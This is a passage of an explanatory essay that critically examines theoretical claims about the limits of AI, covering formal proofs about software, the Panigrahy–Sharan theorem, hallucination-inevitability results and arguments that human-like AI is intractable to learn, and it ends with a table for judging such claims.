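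Claude started from the libraries' fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs to see whether any make it crash. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 of these tests and all inputs under 64 MB. There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, too many to test them all. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that writing proofs suits LLMs particularly well, because the proof checker rejects any nonsense a model writes and the model has to try again.

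A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, the formal statement of what the program should do. Claude's proofs assume a model of one type of processor and of the Linux operating system. A library that never crashes may also still give wrong answers. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) observe in *The proof is in the spec* that when proofs are easy to produce, writing the specification becomes the hard part. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) describe in *AlphaProof Code* how Google DeepMind's AI agents proved security properties of the software library behind the messaging app Signal. The 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines that describe the processor and the required properties, and people have to trust those lines.

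The specification is also the main obstacle to proving that an advanced AI system is safe. Engineers can define a crash exactly, but nobody has a comparable definition of harm to people. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that one exists, so their argument does not address the greatest practical difficulty. A verified kernel could prevent an LLM from opening a file but not from persuading a person to open it. CSER also accepts that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice and calls this a great potential source of risk.

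Alfonseca and colleagues concede that approximate methods might leave only an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". That would be a far better guarantee than anyone can now give for an LLM.

### Accurate, trusted and human-level

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove a limit that applies to each AI system individually. They consider systems that may answer a question or reply "don't know", and they define three properties:

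- A system is *accurate* if every answer it gives is correct. Replying "don't know" does not count against it.
- A group of people *trusts* a system if everyone in the group assumes that it is accurate. The assumption may come from a proof, from tests or from both.
- A system is *human-level* if, whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving it too.

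No system can have all three properties. In the simplest case, an AI system A is asked whether programs halt, and it always finishes and always gives the same reply to the same question. We can write a program G that asks A whether G halts, then loops forever if A replies "halts" and stops if A gives any other reply.

1. If A replied that G halts, G would loop forever and A would be wrong.
2. A is accurate, so it does not give this reply.
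3. G therefore stops.
4. Anyone who trusts A can follow these steps and conclude that G halts. A can never give that answer, so A is not human-level.

The full proof also covers systems that may run forever or reply at random. In that version, the program takes a supposed record of A's run as input and checks it step by step instead of running A, so the check always finishes.

Panigrahy and Sharan use the same method to show that, for any non-trivial property of what programs do, such as never entering a harmful state, some program has the property but A cannot confirm it. This holds as long as A always finishes and running A does not itself decide whether a program has the property. They also extend the result to finite running times. For any time limit T, there is a program with a short proof that it does not stop within T steps, but A must either run for nearly T steps to answer the question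 or reply "don't know".

They also try a weaker standard than accuracy. Suppose A replies at random and always finishes. For each program, A must either always reply "don't know" or reply "halts" with a probability within 0.25 of the program's actual probability of halting. There is still a program that halts with a probability of at least 0.99 but for which A must always reply "don't know".

### What trust contributes

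Lucas's argument requires knowing that a machine is consistent, which Gödel's theorem does not establish. Panigrahy and Sharan avoid this problem by defining trust in an AI system A as the assumption that A is accurate. Their theorem is therefore valid, unlike Lucas's argument, but its conclusion is weaker. They write that they do not aim to separate human reasoning from every AI system.

The word "provably" also becomes weaker if people trust A only because it has passed many tests, since their proof that G halts then rests on the unproved premise that A is accurate. A can derive the same conditional, "if A is accurate, then G halts". But if A asserted that G halts, G would loop forever and the premise would be false. People can draw the conclusion without making the premise false because G consults A and not them.

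Any person or machine that G does not consult has this advantage over A. A second AI system that assumes A is accurate, for example, can also prove that G halts. But the second system cannot prove that the corresponding program, which consults it instead of A, halts. Every improved version of A has the same kind of limitation, as Panigrahy and Sharan point out.

People have such blind spots too. Suppose a mathematician is asked whether a machine will stop, and the machine is built to run forever if she answers yes and to stop otherwise. Colleagues who trust her never to make a mistake can conclude that the machine will stop, but she cannot answer yes without being wrong. By an equivalent definition for people, she would not reason at human level, even though she never makes a mistake. "Human-level" is therefore a much stricter standard here than usual, because a single problem built around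 the system is enough to disqualify it.

Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their theorem is about the worst case and that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They suggest that programs which call a general-purpose AI system may not be far-fetched. Many programs already call LLMs, but few request a prediction of their own behaviour and then do the opposite. The theorem's modest practical lesson is that anyone verifying software that depends on an AI system should not rely on that system alone.

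### Must language models hallucinate?

People normally say that an LLM hallucinates when it presents something false or invented as fact. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) defines the word much more broadly.

In one formal model of hallucination, an LLM is a program that replies to every prompt, and the "ground truth" is a computable function that gives the right reply. Any mismatch between the two is a hallucination.

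"Hallucination is Inevitable" (Xu et al., 2024) proves that no LLM can learn every computable function, so any LLM will hallucinate about some ground truth. A simple example shows this for a single trained model. Let the right reply to each prompt be the model's own reply plus an extra full stop. A program can compute these replies by running the model, so they form a computable ground truth, and the model gets every prompt wrong. The example does not show that the model will be wrong about history or medicine.

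*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) wrongly infers from the theorem that LLMs cannot eliminate their own hallucinations and need outside help, such as document retrieval or human intervention. An LLM with a search tool is still a program, so the same construction applies to it. It also applies to people, because all the replies a person could give in a lifetime would fit in a finite table, and a program could give a different answer each time by adding a full stop to the person's reply.

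By this definition, a model that replies "I don't know" also hallucinates whenever the ground truth is a different reply. In ordinary usage, admitting ignorance is the opposite of hallucinating. If only false assertions count, a model can avoid hallucinating by answering "I don't know" to everything. A more useful system could answer a mathematical question only when a proof assistant has accepted a proof of its answer. It would leave many questions unanswered, but if the axioms are sound and the checker has no bugs, it would never assert a false theorem.

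Even a model that must answer every prompt might rarely be wrong in use. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) argues that enough good training data can make the probability of hallucination negligible. This is consistent with the theorem of Xu and colleagues, because a model could fail on infinitely many prompts that hardly anybody types, such as those longer than a million words.

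In 2024, Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved a result closer to the ordinary problem of hallucination. Roughly, if a model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training data, it must hallucinate at least as often as the share of facts that appeared there exactly once, which might include somebody's birthday. But a model that replies "I don't know" instead of guessing doesn't have to meet the theorem's condition, so it can avoid this limit as well.

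### Confidence that the parts did not supply

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, treats an LLM as an auction in which components with partial knowledge compete to influence the answer. He wants four things to hold for every answer: the components report their knowledge truthfully, the answer contains no more confidence than they supplied, every relevant component contributes, and the answer is the best that the available knowledge supports. He proves that no way of combining the components can guarantee all four when the components compete over a fact they all hold.

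In Karpowicz's second theorem, "hallucination" means excess confidence, which even a true answer can have. Suppose two components give the word that actually comes next probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the system averages these to 0.5. Under a standard logarithmic penalty for poor predictions, the components' average penalty is about 1.74 bits, while the combined prediction's is 1 bit. This kind of accounting treats the difference of about 0.74 bits as confidence that the components did not supply. Yet averaging conflicting forecasts is often sensible and need not produce a false answer.

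Karpowicz's own example suggests a way out. A user asks about the outcome of negotiations between two countries. The model has information that they held talks and that one of them wanted a trade agreement, but none about the outcome. It could invent a 15% cut in tariffs, or report the information it has and say that it has none about the outcome. Karpowicz says that the second reply is truthful and uses all the available knowledge, but that users may find it irritating and unsatisfying. That is a minor drawback for anyone who wants the truth.

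Karpowicz states that the theorem does not show that any output must be false, and that the conflict disappears when the theorem's conditions do not hold. He also distinguishes support from truth. Under suitable conditions, a program can check whether an answer goes beyond the given evidence, but an answer that stays within the evidence will still be false if the evidence is wrong.

### Is human-like behaviour too hard to learn?

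Iris van Rooij and colleagues made a broader argument in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), that creating human-like intelligence by learning from data is "intrinsically computationally intractable", meaning that the work required grows too fast for any realistic computer. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) sets out their argument and its main flaw.

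Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who receives samples of situations, each paired with what a person did. She has to find a program, no longer than a given limit, that chooses suitable behaviour noticeably more often than chance. They relate her task to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, in which the data are strings of digits, each labelled 0 or 1. Either some short, efficient program predicts every label, or no short program does appreciably better than guessing, and the task is to find out which.

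If Ingenia had a fast method that worked on all data, she could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance. She would run it on the strings, test the resulting program on new ones, and conclude that the labels were predictable if the program beat chance. Computer scientists have strong theoretical reasons to think Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast solution, so such a method probably doesn't exist.

Guerzhoy objects that the argument starts with records of human behaviour, but its proof requires Ingenia's method to work on data from any source that a fast program can sample. Some such sources are unlearnable, for example those that scramble their data with a cryptographic function. Nobody has shown that human behaviour is unlearnable, and it has a great deal of structure, as when a chess player's moves obey the rules of chess.

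He also shows that the argument would rule out tasks machines can already do. If we replace "human behaviour" with "the right labels for the photographs in ImageNet", an image collection, the mathematics stays the same, but neural networks learned to label those photographs in 2012. The argument would apply equally to telling bright images from dark ones, which is easy.

Intractability describes how the work grows as problems get larger, so success at one size does not refute the theorem. For the same reason, the theorem does not rule out human-like AI at the size people want to build. LLMs already predict human text far better than chance, and some imitate people well enough to pass five-minute Turing tests.

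Guerzhoy argues that to repair the proof, its defenders would have to define human behaviour precisely and show that it is hard to learn even for a method designed to suit it. Image networks learn quickly partly because their design fits the structure of natural images. Children also learn human behaviour from limited experience, presumably with help from what evolution built into their brains. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved that human-like AI is unlearnable, and does not claim to have proved that it is learnable.

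### Four questions about an impossibility claim

Before accepting that a theorem limits AI, it helps to ask whether it concerns typical cases or only the worst case, whether it applies to a particular program or only rules out a single method that works for all programs, whether people have the same limit, and whether its terms have their ordinary meanings.

| Result | Worst or typical case? | One program or all? | Does it bind people? | Do the terms match ordinary use? |
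|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm is undecidable (Alfonseca and colleagues) | Worst | A single method for all programs | Yes, unless people can do what no program can | "Containment" must also allow every harmless action |
| Accurate, trusted systems are not human-level (Panigrahy and Sharan) | Worst | Each system, on a program built around it | Yes, if a machine consults them in the same way | "Human-level" allows no exceptions |
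| LLMs must hallucinate (Xu and colleagues) | Worst | Each LLM, about some ground truth | Yes | No, "I don't know" can count as hallucination |
| Answers cannot have all four ideal properties (Karpowicz) | Only questions that make components compete | Any system that fits the model | Perhaps, if brains combine competing sources in a similar way | No, a true answer can be a hallucination |
| Human-like behaviour is intractable to learn (van Rooij and colleagues) | Worst | A single method for all data sources | Yes, people cannot learn every pattern either | No, the "human" data can come from any source |
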